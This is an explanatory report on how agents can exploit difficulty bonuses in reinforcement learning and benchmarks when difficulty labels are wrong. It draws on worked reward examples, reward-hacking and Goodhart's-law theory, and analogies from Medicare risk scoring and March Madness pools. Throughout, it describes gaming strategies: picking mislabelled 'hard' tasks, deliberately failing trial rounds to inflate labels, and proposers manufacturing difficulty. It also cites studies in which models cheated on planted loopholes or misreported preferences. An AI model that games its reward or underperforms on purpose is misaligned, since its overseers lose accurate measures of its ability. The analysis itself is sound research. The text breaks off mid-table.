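# How agents exploit difficulty bonuses when the difficulty labels are wrong

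## What is a difficulty bonus, and why is it used?

A difficulty bonus is extra reward, score or training weight that depends on how hard a task is supposed to be. For example, a quiz might give one point for an ordinary question and two for a question marked "hard", to encourage contestants to stretch themselves. If a few easy questions are marked "hard" by mistake, a contestant who can spot them earns double points for ordinary work, and nobody can tell this from the scoreboard.

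The mark on the question is a *difficulty label*. Other examples are tournament seeds, benchmark tiers, human ratings, and earlier counts of how often someone got the task right. The label stands in for *actual difficulty*, which depends on who is attempting the task. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) defines actual difficulty as one minus the probability that the current model solves the problem. A problem that a model solves nine times in ten has a difficulty of 0.1 for that model, but it may have a difficulty of 0.8 for a weaker model or for the same model earlier in its training. The probability can't be observed directly, only estimated from the *pass rate*, which is the fraction of sampled attempts that are correct. A pass rate from eight attempts is a rough estimate.

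There are two ways to exploit a wrong difficulty label. The contestant above uses *selection within a label*, which means choosing, from tasks with the same label, the ones that are easier than their label indicates. The other way is *label manipulation*, which means getting a harder label onto a task without making the task more useful or more demanding in the intended way. For example, if the organisers set the marks from a trial round, a contestant could fail the trial on purpose to make the tasks seem harder.

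### The parts of a training scheme

Most of the current interest in difficulty bonuses comes from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, an agent receives a number called the reward for what it does and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from a *verifier*, a program or judge that marks each attempt correct or incorrect. For example, *CompassPlay* (2026) uses a Python interpreter to check code and the compiler for Lean, a proof-checking language, to check theorems.

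The *solver* is the model that attempts the tasks and trains on the results. Some schemes add a *proposer*, which writes tasks for the solver and receives a reward that depends on how the solver does. One network can play both roles. A *curriculum* is a plan for which tasks the solver sees at each stage of training, traditionally with easy ones first.

### Why designers pay for difficulty

*Unlocking the Potential of Difficulty Prior in RL-based Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) calls the obvious alternative a flat reward, which gives one point for any correct answer, whatever the question. Under a flat reward, an agent that can pick its own tasks has a strong incentive to choose the easiest ones it can find.

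Most language models cannot choose their training tasks, but *GRPO-LEAD* (Zhang and Zuo, 2025) argues that a flat reward still tilts training towards simple questions, which the model more readily answers correctly, and that the model may get worse at hard ones as a result. However, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) shows that under a plain flat reward, a task's influence on the model is proportional, other things equal, to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. Influence is greatest when p is 0.5, and about a fifth as large when p is 0.05 or 0.95. A flat reward therefore neglects very easy tasks as well as very hard ones. Easier tasks have more influence when most of the training set is hard for the model, because their success rates are then closer to 0.5 and improve first.

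A different argument starts from tasks that teach the model nothing. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard method for training reasoning models, samples several attempts at the same task and scores each one against the others. This score, called the *advantage*, sets how strongly the training update reinforces or discourages the attempt. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is no difference to score, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

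This is common. *SPEED-RL* (2025) gave two small mathematics models 50 attempts at each of 1,000 training problems. One model never solved 34% of them, and the other never solved 25.8%. In one training run from *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), the model made four attempts per problem. All four received the same score about 69% of the time, and in most of those cases all four were wrong. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards such problems and draws replacements. Adding that step raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of its changes.

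The concern that an agent will collect most of its reward from easy tasks supports a reward that rises with difficulty, while the concern about wasted attempts supports favoring medium tasks over easy and hard ones. Li and colleagues' experiments, which select problems by pass rate and use no bonus, suggest that some extra difficulty helps but more of it hurts. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a model that stayed with medium problems throughout reached 64.5% accuracy. Moving on to moderately harder problems gave 65.9%, and going one band further gave 64.1%. These gaps are small and come from three runs each on one data set, so they don't reliably locate the turning point, though there probably is one.

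Difficulty labels are used because measuring actual difficulty takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) based its estimates on 128 attempts per problem, then tried having GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, rate the problems using a rubric, which takes less computation. *AdaCuRL* (2025) also saves computation by making a rough first estimate across a large data set and sampling repeatedly only for a subset. Even a careful measurement becomes outdated as the solver keeps learning.

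### From curricula to bonuses

The idea of using difficulty in training is older than language models. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) traces it in supervised learning to Jeffrey Elman, who trained a small network on grammar in 1993 and stressed "starting small". Yoshua Bengio and colleagues named and first formalized curriculum learning in 2009. According to *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), they suggested that easy examples give the learner a smoother problem to start with. The approach spread to robotics and game-playing agents.

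Weinshall, Cohen and Amir (2018) proved in *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* that, for linear regression, training converges faster on easier examples. They defined an example's difficulty as the error that the best possible model would still make on it, so difficulty stayed the same as the learner improved. They noted that a human teacher's ranking may not match what is hard for the machine, and used a second network to rank the examples instead.

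Those older results were mixed, and the 2020 survey mentions cases where the best order ran from hard to easy. The case for ordering tasks by difficulty looks weak for language models. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained several models of up to 9 billion parameters on synthetic arithmetic and logic puzzles. The difficulty labels were exact because they came from the puzzles' structure, such as the number of inference steps. Easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules did not consistently do better than drawing tasks at random. On arithmetic chains of eleven steps or more, the smallest Llama model scored 27% with random order and 28% with the curriculum. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) tested several measures of difficulty on ordinary mathematics problems and also found no ordering that was best everywhere.

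Difficulty is still used, increasingly to decide how much an attempt should count. Decugis and colleagues list more than a dozen training rules that weight tasks by how often the model solves them, and many of these rules give harder tasks more weight.

### Four places where a label can act

A difficulty label can determine which tasks an agent trains on. In Li and colleagues' scheme, a problem contributes to training only while its measured pass rate falls within the current band. This is not strictly a bonus, since no success earns more than another, but it is similar to one because leaving a task out amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

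A difficulty bonus can also change the weight of a training update. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule much like the quiz's. The model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and if some but fewer than half succeed, the rule doubles the advantage of the correct ones. The rule beat the standard methods it was compared with by about 5% in average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, which partly explains the appeal of such rules. Unlike in the quiz, the difficulty label is computed from the model's own current attempts, and the model doesn't choose the next problem.

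*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes a reward that is closer to the quiz in one respect, because others set the difficulty labels in advance. The method uses solutions from three other models to sort each programming task's test cases into easy, medium and hard, and it gives a larger reward for passing a hard case. If the model in training finds a "hard" case trivial, it still earns the larger reward each time it passes.

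A difficulty bonus can also go to a proposer, the agent that writes tasks for a solver. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) set the proposer's reward to one minus the solver's average success rate, or to zero if the solver always or never succeeds. The proposer's reward is 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one it gets right seven times in eight. Because the proposer writes the tasks it is rewarded for, it has far more opportunity to manipulate the difficulty labels than a solver does. *CompassPlay* also points out that the formula gives the same reward for two tasks with the same pass rate, even when the solver learns much more from one of them.

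Finally, difficulty labels can be used to weight benchmark scores, with no training involved. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that manage computer infrastructure, gives each check a weight of one minus its pass rate, plus 0.1. A check that no system passed therefore counts eleven times as much as one that every system passed. Benchmarks without explicit weights also give some difficulty levels more influence, though unintentionally. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) observes that an ordinary average is most sensitive to the difficulty range with the most questions.

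### Wrong labels, wrong answers and reward hacking

*Difficulty noise* is an error in the label for how hard a task is, such as an easy question marked "hard". A right answer still counts as right, but it earns the wrong number of points. *Answer noise* is an error in the key or checker used to judge whether a solution is correct. If the quiz's answer sheet lists the wrong capital of Australia, a contestant who gives the right one doesn't get the points.

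Most experiments on "noisy labels" in this field study answer noise, where the answer key is wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose. Losses were already measurable at 20–30%, and accuracy on AIME problems dropped by 11.4% when every key was wrong. These figures do not apply to difficulty noise, which corrupts a different part of the reward. But the two can occur together, because a wrong key makes correct attempts fail, which lowers the pass rate and makes the task look hard.

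*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines *reward hacking* as getting a high reward "by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation process" instead of doing the intended task. Specification gaming is the broader term for any case where an agent meets the letter of an objective but misses its point. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. If the agent may adopt any policy, including randomised ones, this condition holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. Nearly any imperfect difficulty bonus is therefore hackable in principle, though the definition doesn't measure how much damage follows.

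The quiz contestant gave correct answers and broke no rule, but may still be hacking. If the contestant gives up on the truly hard questions to hunt for mislabelled ones, the score rises while what the organisers cared about declines, which violates Skalse and colleagues' condition. If the contestant still answers everything they would have answered anyway, the only harm is an inflated score. Deliberately failing the trial round to change the marks is a much clearer case of hacking.

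### What researchers have tested

No one appears to have published an experiment that attaches a bonus to fixed difficulty labels, some of them wrong, lets a language model choose among the tasks, and tests whether it learns to pick those labeled harder than they are. Tournament seeds and betting odds combine fixed labels with people who make choices with something at stake, but they are relevant to AI training only by analogy.

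Researchers have directly tested several parts of this account. Gan and colleagues' experiments show that weighting updates by measured difficulty changes what a model learns. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the effect of errors in a curriculum. Its agents, in simple simulated worlds, follow a map of which task should come after which, and the experimenters replaced some of the steps with random jumps. On a set of grid puzzles, the share that the agent solved fell from 76% with the intact map to 67% with a tenth of the steps randomised and 43% with half randomised. This is a related mechanism, since the map only chose the next task, and the agent had no bonus to collect and no choice to make.

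*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in three puzzle games, including Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, and varied how hard each game was. Most of the five models tested cheated more as the games got harder. This suggests that a bonus that steers agents towards hard tasks also steers them towards the tasks where they are most likely to cheat. The study didn't test wrong labels, though, since its difficulty settings were accurate and it gave no bonus for harder games.

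## When can an agent profit from a wrong difficulty label?

Suppose an agent can attempt either an easy task, which pays 1 for success, or a hard task, which pays 1 + b, where b is the difficulty bonus. Failure pays nothing. If the agent's chances of success are p_easy and p_hard, it earns p_easy on average from the easy task and (1 + b) × p_hard from the hard one. These are equal when

b = p_easy / p_hard − 1

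This is the break-even bonus. An agent that maximizes reward will choose easy tasks if the bonus is below this value and hard tasks if it is above. The formula assumes that both attempts take the same time and that only average reward matters. But p_hard is usually an average over many tasks with the same label, which can hide large differences between them.

### A bonus that is right on average

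Suppose an agent solves easy tasks with probability 0.6, and tasks labelled "hard" with probability 0.3 on average. The break-even bonus is 0.6/0.3 − 1 = 1, so a success on a "hard" task earns a reward of 2 instead of 1. An agent that knows only the labels then averages 0.6 per attempt on either kind of task, so the bonus seems exactly right.

Suppose half of the "hard" tasks really have a success probability of 0.5 and the other half 0.1. The break-even bonus would be 0.2 for the first group and 5 for the second, so a bonus of 1 is too high for the easier tasks and too low for the harder ones. An agent that can tell them apart earns an average of 1.0 per attempt on the easier tasks, and would earn only 0.2 on the harder ones.

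An agent's total gain depends on which tasks it can choose from. If it is offered one random "hard" task and one easy task, it takes the "hard" task when its chance of success is 0.5 and the easy task otherwise, which averages 0.8. If it can choose freely from a large pool, it always picks a "hard" task with a 0.5 chance of success and averages 1.0. In both cases, it never attempts the truly hard tasks that the bonus was meant to encourage.

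An agent can profit from wrong labels without perfect information. The middle row of this table is for an agent whose clue about which kind of "hard" task it has is right three times in four.

| What the agent knows | Average reward with one random "hard" task beside an easy one | Average reward with free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Only the label | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A clue that is right 75% of the time | 0.7 | 0.8 |
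| The true odds | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Changing the size of the bonus is of limited help. With a bonus below 0.2, no "hard" task is worth attempting. Between 0.2 and 5, an informed agent that sees one random "hard" task at a time attempts only the easier ones. Above 5, it also attempts the truly hard ones, but the reward per success is then more than 6. If the agent can choose freely among the tasks, no bonus is large enough to make it prefer the truly hard ones, because any increase adds five times as much to the expected reward for a task with a 0.5 chance of success as for one with a 0.1 chance.

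The designer may not notice any of this, because a success rate of 0.5 on "hard" tasks instead of the expected 0.3 looks like improvement by the agent. A designer who concluded that the labels were too harsh might cut the bonus to 0.2. That would remove the extra profit, but an attempt at a truly hard task would then earn just 0.12. Exam boards face a similar problem when candidates choose their questions. Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, point out that fair scoring then requires an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions chosen. The adjustment depends on missing data about how candidates would have done on the questions they skipped.

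### Why unbiased errors don't cancel out

The gain in the example follows a general formula. Write m for the payoff multiplier, 1 + b, and suppose the bonus is at break-even for the average task with the label. When an informed agent sees a task with true success probability p, it gains m × (p − mean p) by taking the task if p is above average. If p is below average, it takes the easy task and loses nothing. Its average gain over an agent that knows only the label is therefore

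m · E[max(p − mean p, 0)]

where E means the average over tasks with that label. In the example this is 2 × (½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0) = 0.2, the difference between 0.6 and 0.8.

The errors in the example average to zero, because half of the tasks are easier than the label indicates by 0.2 and half are harder by 0.2. The agent still profits from them by accepting the easier tasks and declining the harder ones. Its gain is half of m times the average size of the error, so the gain disappears only when all tasks with the same label are equally hard. If the true probabilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, an informed agent gains about 0.08 per offer when m is 2, a 13% increase over 0.6.

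### Where the bonuses go when the agent can't choose

Suppose the agent has to attempt every "hard" task. It earns 0.6 on average, as the designer planned, so it gains nothing from the wrong labels. But in 100 attempts, it succeeds at 25 of the 50 easier tasks and only 5 of the 50 truly hard ones, so five sixths of its bonuses are for easier tasks.

The "hard" tasks that the agent solves have an average success probability of E[p²]/E[p], which here is 0.13/0.3, or 0.433, compared with 0.3 for all "hard" tasks. The difference equals the variance of p divided by its mean, so it also grows as tasks with the same label vary more in difficulty. A count of "hard" tasks solved will therefore overstate what the agent can do, even if the agent has no strategy. The effect on a model in training depends on the training method.

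### Four ways for a label to be wrong

*Random error* comes from estimating difficulty with too few attempts. Suppose every task in a pool has a true success probability of 0.5, and the designer measures each with eight attempts. One task in 32 will be solved exactly once, by bad luck, and get a pass rate of 0.125. If the designer sets bonuses directly from these pass rates, that task gets a bonus of 3 even though it is no harder than the others. An agent could then profit just by picking the tasks labeled hardest, without knowing which labels are wrong.

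Random error is large in practice. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, tested a small language model on 1,023 mathematics problems and counted a problem as hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, the sets of hard problems from repeated measurements overlapped by only 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 would mean identical sets. They project that an overlap of 0.9 would take 242 attempts per problem. Most of the disagreement was about problems near the 10% cut-off. A problem slightly too easy to count as hard can therefore be labelled hard by mistake, and if the bonus is all-or-nothing, solving that problem earns the full amount.

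Labels are *biased* when they are wrong in the same direction. If the "hard" tasks in the example averaged 0.4 instead of 0.3, any agent could earn 0.8 by choosing them. Bias is the easiest fault to exploit and probably the easiest to fix, since the average pass rate reveals it. One likely source of bias is measuring the labels on a different model. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) changed the model while keeping the problems and the length limit the same, and 32.3% of the problems moved between never solved, sometimes solved and always solved. Shortening the length limit also made the same problems look much harder. Changing the model can reorder the problems by difficulty as well as shift their average pass rate, so correcting the average may still leave errors to exploit.

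The fault in the worked example is *coarseness*, meaning that one label covers tasks of different difficulty. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, collected results on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks for AI agents. When they labeled every task with the average difficulty of its benchmark, the labels had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the difficulties estimated from the results (1 would be a perfect match in order). But the labels couldn't rank any two tasks within the same benchmark. Fixing this requires finer labels, because a more precise average would still give every task in a benchmark the same label.

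*Staleness* means that a label was once right but the agent has since changed. Li and colleagues trained a model on problems in a fixed order, based on its success rates before training. Late in the run, the model could solve the next 500 problems 56% of the time, up from 40% before training. In another run, only 21% of the problems that started in the medium band were still there at the end, although the overall ranking changed much less (rank correlation 0.81). *DARE* (2026) found that the errors of existing difficulty estimates began to grow after about 40 training steps. Staleness acts partly like bias, because most tasks get easier as the model learns. But some get easier faster than others, which adds to the spread of difficulty within each label.

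### Choosing tasks and changing labels

An agent can earn more by changing the labels than by selecting tasks under the existing ones. In the example, an agent that got an easy task relabelled "hard" would earn 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 per attempt, more than the 1.0 from perfect selection. If one deliberate failure in a trial round changed the label, the agent would give up at most 0.6 in the trial and gain an extra 0.6 on every later attempt at that task. A proposer can instead manufacture the difficulty directly.

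American health insurance offers an analogy, with rough dollar estimates for both kinds of exploitation. Medicare, the public program for older people, pays private insurers more for members with a higher risk score, which predicts medical costs partly from recorded diagnoses. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that these plans will cost $76 billion more in 2026 than traditional Medicare would have spent on the same people. It links $57 billion of this to favorable selection, in which people who cost less than their risk scores predict are more likely to join. Another $22 billion comes from "coding intensity", in which the same person has more diagnoses on record, and so a higher score, when enrolled in a private plan. The two amounts add up to more than $76 billion because a small factor partly offsets them.

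These estimates are disputed. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which advocates for the private plans, cites a government analysis that puts the coding difference at 1.5–2%, much lower than the commission's estimate. The causes matter more for the analogy than the exact amounts. The commission notes that favorable selection can arise without any action by the plans, for example because people who rarely use medical care prefer them. Higher coding can come from fraud or from more thorough records. An agent can likewise profit from wrong labels without intending to, so a designer can't infer intent from the profit.

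Some evidence suggests that language models will change what they report when doing so benefits them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) assumed that its models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had language models report their preferences under various rules for matching participants with places. The models misreported heavily under the Boston mechanism, which can reward people for misstating their preferences. Rules that make honesty the best strategy worked even better on the models than on humans. This evidence is related but indirect, since the models misstated their own preferences rather than the difficulty of a task.

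### What exploitation requires

An agent can profit from a wrong difficulty label only if it has some influence over its tasks or their labels. Even slight influence can be enough. For example, an agent that has to attempt every task may still be able to give up early on some and spend the time on others.

An agent that chooses its tasks also needs information that the labels lack, unless the labels are biased or the designer has taken noisy ones at face value. Task descriptions and other features available before any attempt can provide such information. Krsteski and Meyer trained a predictor on them, and its predictions had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.40 within each benchmark and 0.23 on benchmarks it hadn't seen. These predictions are much less informative than the true odds, but the bonus in the worked example is exactly at break-even, so any clue better than chance is worth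 something.

Language models differ in how well they can use such information about themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each task, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered. Every model was overconfident, but most could tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones better than chance, and their decisions roughly matched their own estimates. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and its profit stayed near zero.

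These models are now old, and the contracts had neither difficulty labels nor bonuses, so this is again a related mechanism. Overconfidence would also matter less for an agent that can freely choose among "hard" tasks, because it only has to rank them correctly, and inflating every estimate by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

Finally, the bonus must be large enough to make up for the lower odds of success and the effort of searching. In the example, it must exceed 0.2 for the easier "hard" tasks to yield more reward than the easy ones. With the bonus at 1, an agent must inspect two "hard" tasks on average to find one with odds of 0.5, which raises its reward from 0.6 to 1.0. Searching is therefore worthwhile if each inspection takes less than 0.2 off that reward, so wrong labels do the designer more harm when inspection takes little effort.

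### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

Decision theory has a closely related problem. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the size of the effect when all the options have the same true value. The average disappointment is about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error with three options, and about two standard deviations with thirty.

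The remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with prior knowledge, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. For the pool of identical tasks measured with eight attempts, a designer who knew that the tasks were about equally hard would treat a pass rate of 0.125 as bad luck and give no bonus.

It doesn't work for the main example, where 0.3 is already the best estimate for someone who knows only the label. There the agent's choice is evidence. A "hard" task that an informed agent picks has a success probability of 0.5, and the designer would have to account for that before setting the bonus. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper confirms that disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, because errors are then less likely to change which option looks best. An agent exploiting a label, by contrast, gains more when the true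 odds behind it are further apart.

Goodhart's law is the broader idea that a measure stops working once people optimize for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four types. In the regressional type, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. In the extremal type, optimization reaches extreme cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal. In the causal type, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. In the adversarial type, another agent with different aims causes the failure.

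Label manipulation and selection within a label both belong to the adversarial type of Goodhart's law. The best-known example of this type is the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a "normal cobra effect" because the agent changes what causes the measure, as it does in label manipulation. Selection within a label fits their "non-causal cobra effect", in which the agent responds to an incentive through selection alone and makes regressional errors worse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that the regressional type seems the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule. As the main example shows, however, this is much harder when the agent doing the selecting knows more than the designer.

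El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage from over-optimizing a measure depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. They call Goodhart's law weak if over-optimizing is useless for the goal, and strong if it is harmful. Their proof isn't about difficulty bonuses, but large gaps are a concern here because the break-even bonus has no upper limit. If easy tasks have a reward of 1 and succeed 60% of the time, a task with a measured success rate of 0.01 should have a reward of 60. If that task is actually an easy one with the wrong label, the agent earns an average of 36 per attempt instead of 0.6. A few such errors could outweigh everything else the agent does, which is a good reason to cap the bonus.

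### Can selection be harmless, or even useful?

Choosing the easier "hard" tasks is not always bad, depending on the designer's purpose. In the worked example, suppose the designer values each success at its break-even reward, which is 1.2 for a task with a 0.5 chance of success and 6 for a task with a 0.1 chance. An attempt at either task is then worth 0.6 on average. If the agent chooses the easier tasks, its average reward rises from 0.6 to 1.0 while the value of its work stays the same. The designer gives more reward than the work is worth, and the agent's score is inflated.

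Selection does harm if the designer cares more about the truly hard tasks and values each success on them at 10. Random attempts at "hard" tasks are then worth 0.8 on average, and selected ones only 0.6. A similar problem affects benchmarks meant to show whether a model can solve very hard problems, since an agent that avoids those problems provides no evidence about them.

In training, however, an agent that exploits the labels may end up with a better set of tasks than one that takes "hard" tasks at random. Decugis and colleagues showed that under a flat reward, a task's influence on the model is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the tasks with a success rate of 0.5 and 0.09 for those with a success rate of 0.1. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) provides related evidence from a comparison of several rewards for choosing a coding agent's training tasks. Rewarding difficulty alone did worst,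 at 3 points behind the paper's own method, which favors tasks whose training updates point in a useful direction. Rewarding tasks with success rates near 0.5 was 1.6 points behind that method.

Outdated labels do not always harm training. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a model trained in a fixed order reached 65.2% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training, even though the difficulty estimates behind that order were badly out of date. The experiment had no bonus and gave the model no choice, so it shows only that wrong labels can be harmless when the model cannot exploit them.

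The argument for useful selection has limits even in training. The easy tasks in the example have a p(1 − p) of 0.24, almost the same as the 0.5 tasks, so by this measure the designer doubles the reward for almost no extra benefit. A success rate near 0.5 also doesn't guarantee a useful lesson. *Socratic-SWE* reports that many of the tasks favored by the 0.5 reward depended on obscure details of software libraries, where the model sometimes got lucky but learned nothing it could use elsewhere.

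## What do tournament seeds and betting odds show?

Every March, the best US college basketball teams play a knockout tournament called March Madness. After a few preliminary games, 64 men's teams remain, in four regions of 16. A committee of university and conference administrators ranks the teams in each region from 1 (strongest) to 16 (weakest), and these ranks are called seeds. In the first round, the 1 seed plays the 16 seed, the 2 seed plays the 15 seed, and so on. A win by the weaker seed is called an upset. According to *Researchers explore accuracy of NCAA men's basketball tournament seeding* (2014), the committee had never revealed how it decides the seeds.

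Before the first round, fans fill out a bracket by picking a winner for each of the 63 games, and many enter it in a prediction pool with friends or colleagues. The broadcaster ESPN received 26.5 million brackets for its 2026 contest, according to the Associated Press' *Well, it was fun while it lasted* (2026). The most common scoring system gives 1 point for a correct pick in the first round and doubles the value each round, up to 32 points for the champion. Picking the better seed in every game does well under this system, but many fans find it dull, so some pools add an upset bonus, which gives extra points for correctly picking a weaker seed to win.

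In a tournament pool, an upset bonus is a difficulty bonus, and the seeds are its difficulty labels. Each pick is an attempt, which succeeds if the team wins. Contestants can't change the seeds or the results, so they can exploit the bonus only by picking the likeliest upsets among games with the same seeds. Pools are only an analogy for AI training, since contestants predict other people's games instead of attempting tasks themselves. But they are a useful test because betting odds give a second, finer estimate of difficulty for every game.

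### Setting the bonus

Robison (2025), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Chalk Brackets in March Madness*, worked out how large an upset bonus should be. Historically, 5 seeds have beaten 12 seeds 65% of the time. Suppose a correct pick earns 1 point, plus the difference between the seeds if it is an upset. The difference here is 7, so the two picks are worth, on average:

- 5 seed: 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 points
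- 12 seed: 0.35 × (1 + 7) = 2.8 points

Nobody trying to score points would pick the 5 seed. Robison's solution is to multiply the seed difference by a factor x that makes the two picks equal:

0.65 = 0.35 × (1 + 7x)

This gives x ≈ 0.12, which is the break-even bonus from the previous section (0.65/0.35 − 1, or 0.86) divided by the seven places between the seeds. At least one real pool uses a similar factor. Appalachian State University's *2025 NCAA contest edition* (2025) gives 10 points for a first-round win and adds the seed difference for an upset, so its factor is 0.1.

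The same calculation works for the other pairings. BracketOdds, a project at the University of Illinois, lists first-round results for the 39 tournaments from 1985 to 2024, with 156 games for each pairing. The last two columns of this table are calculated from those results.

| Pairing | Wins by the weaker seed, out of 156 | Break-even bonus (points) | Break-even factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 2 | 76 | 5.07 |
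| 2–15 | 11 | 12.2 | 0.94 |
| 3–14 | 23 | 4.8 | 0.43 |
| 4–13 | 33 | 2.7 | 0.30 |
| 5–12 | 55 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 6–11 | 61 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 7–10 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 8–9 | 81 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

No single factor fits every pairing. A factor of 0.12 fits the 5–12 and 6–11 games, but the 1–16 game would need one about 40 times as large, though that estimate is shaky because it depends on only two wins. With a factor of 1, the bonus equals the seed difference, and every weaker seed except the 16 is the better first-round pick.

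One reason is that the bonus grows at the wrong rate. Prescott (2025), in *Seeding Statistics of Elimination Tournaments*, fitted a curve to 2,833 men's tournament games and found that each extra place between the seeds multiplies the better team's odds of winning by about 1.17. The break-even bonus therefore grows exponentially with the seed difference, while a bonus proportional to the difference grows linearly. The curve is only a rough fit. It gives a 5 seed a 76% chance against a 12 seed, well above the 65% in the records, so the seed difference alone is not a reliable measure of difficulty.

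The problem is different in 8–9 games, where there may be no lower chance of success for a bonus to make up for. The 9 seeds have won 81 of 156 games, slightly more than half, but that margin could be luck, and their true chance may well be exactly one half. In that case the break-even bonus is zero, and any positive bonus makes the 9 seed the better pick. Only a penalty for picking the 9 seed, or an exemption for this pairing, would avoid that.

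Robison accepts this flaw in his final design, which adds half the pick's normal value for an upset in any round, whatever the seeds. To keep people from gaming the bonus, he chose the design with a formula that counted an overvalued underdog as five times as bad as an overvalued favorite. He estimates that a weaker seed is still worth more only in 8–9 games and when comparing 3 seeds with 2 seeds as champions.

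### Turning odds into probabilities

All these calculations treat teams with the same seed as interchangeable, but bookmakers set separate odds for each team. In the American format, a positive number is the profit on a winning $100 bet. A bet at +700 breaks even if it wins 100/(700 + 100) = 12.5% of the time. A negative number is the stake needed to win $100, so a bet at −450 breaks even if it wins 450/(450 + 100) = 81.8% of the time.

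These implied probabilities are slightly too high because bookmakers build in a profit margin. In the 2026 odds listed in theScore's *March Madness*, the top nine teams' implied chances of winning the title add up to 103%, although the chances for all teams should total 100%.

A simple way to remove the bookmaker's margin is to divide each implied probability by the total for all possible outcomes. In each region, the teams seeded 1, 8, 9 and 16 compete for one place in the third round, the "Sweet 16". In the South region in 2026, the implied probabilities were 81.8% for Florida (the 1 seed), 11.8% for Clemson (8) and 12.5% for Iowa (9). These add up to 106.1%, leaving out the 16 seed, whose chance was tiny. Dividing by 1.061 gives 77.1% for Florida, 11.1% for Clemson and 11.8% for Iowa. This assumes that the bookmaker takes the same proportional margin on each team.

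For single games, bookmakers also publish a point spread, which is roughly the number of points by which they expect the favorite to win. Kaplan and Garstka (2001), in *March Madness and the Office Pool*, turn the spread into a probability by assuming that the final margin follows a bell curve centered on it. The favorite's chance is then

Φ(spread / σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value and σ is the standard deviation of the margin. Their model puts σ at about 13 points for most games, while earlier work that they cite used 10. With a value of 11, a 2.5-point favorite wins 59% of the time and an 11.5-point favorite wins 85%.

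Teams with the same seed can have very different betting odds. In 2026, the four 6 seeds' implied chances of reaching the Sweet 16 ranged from 14% for North Carolina to 43% for Tennessee, before removing the bookmaker's margin. Some of this spread comes from the teams' possible opponents. North Carolina's group included Illinois, a much heavier favorite than Virginia, the 3 seed in Tennessee's group.

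### What an odds-reader gains

If a 2026 pool used Robison's factor of 0.12, an upset would earn 1.84 points in a 5–12 game, 1.6 in a 6–11 game and 1.12 in an 8–9 game. The table shows seven first-round games, with spreads from theScore and the Associated Press and probabilities calculated with a standard deviation of 11.

| Game, with seeds | Spread | Weaker seed's chance | Expected points, better seed | Expected points, weaker seed |
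|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Tech (5) – Akron (12) | Texas Tech by 7.5 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Wisconsin (5) – High Point (12) | Wisconsin by 9.5 | 19% | 0.81 | 0.36 |
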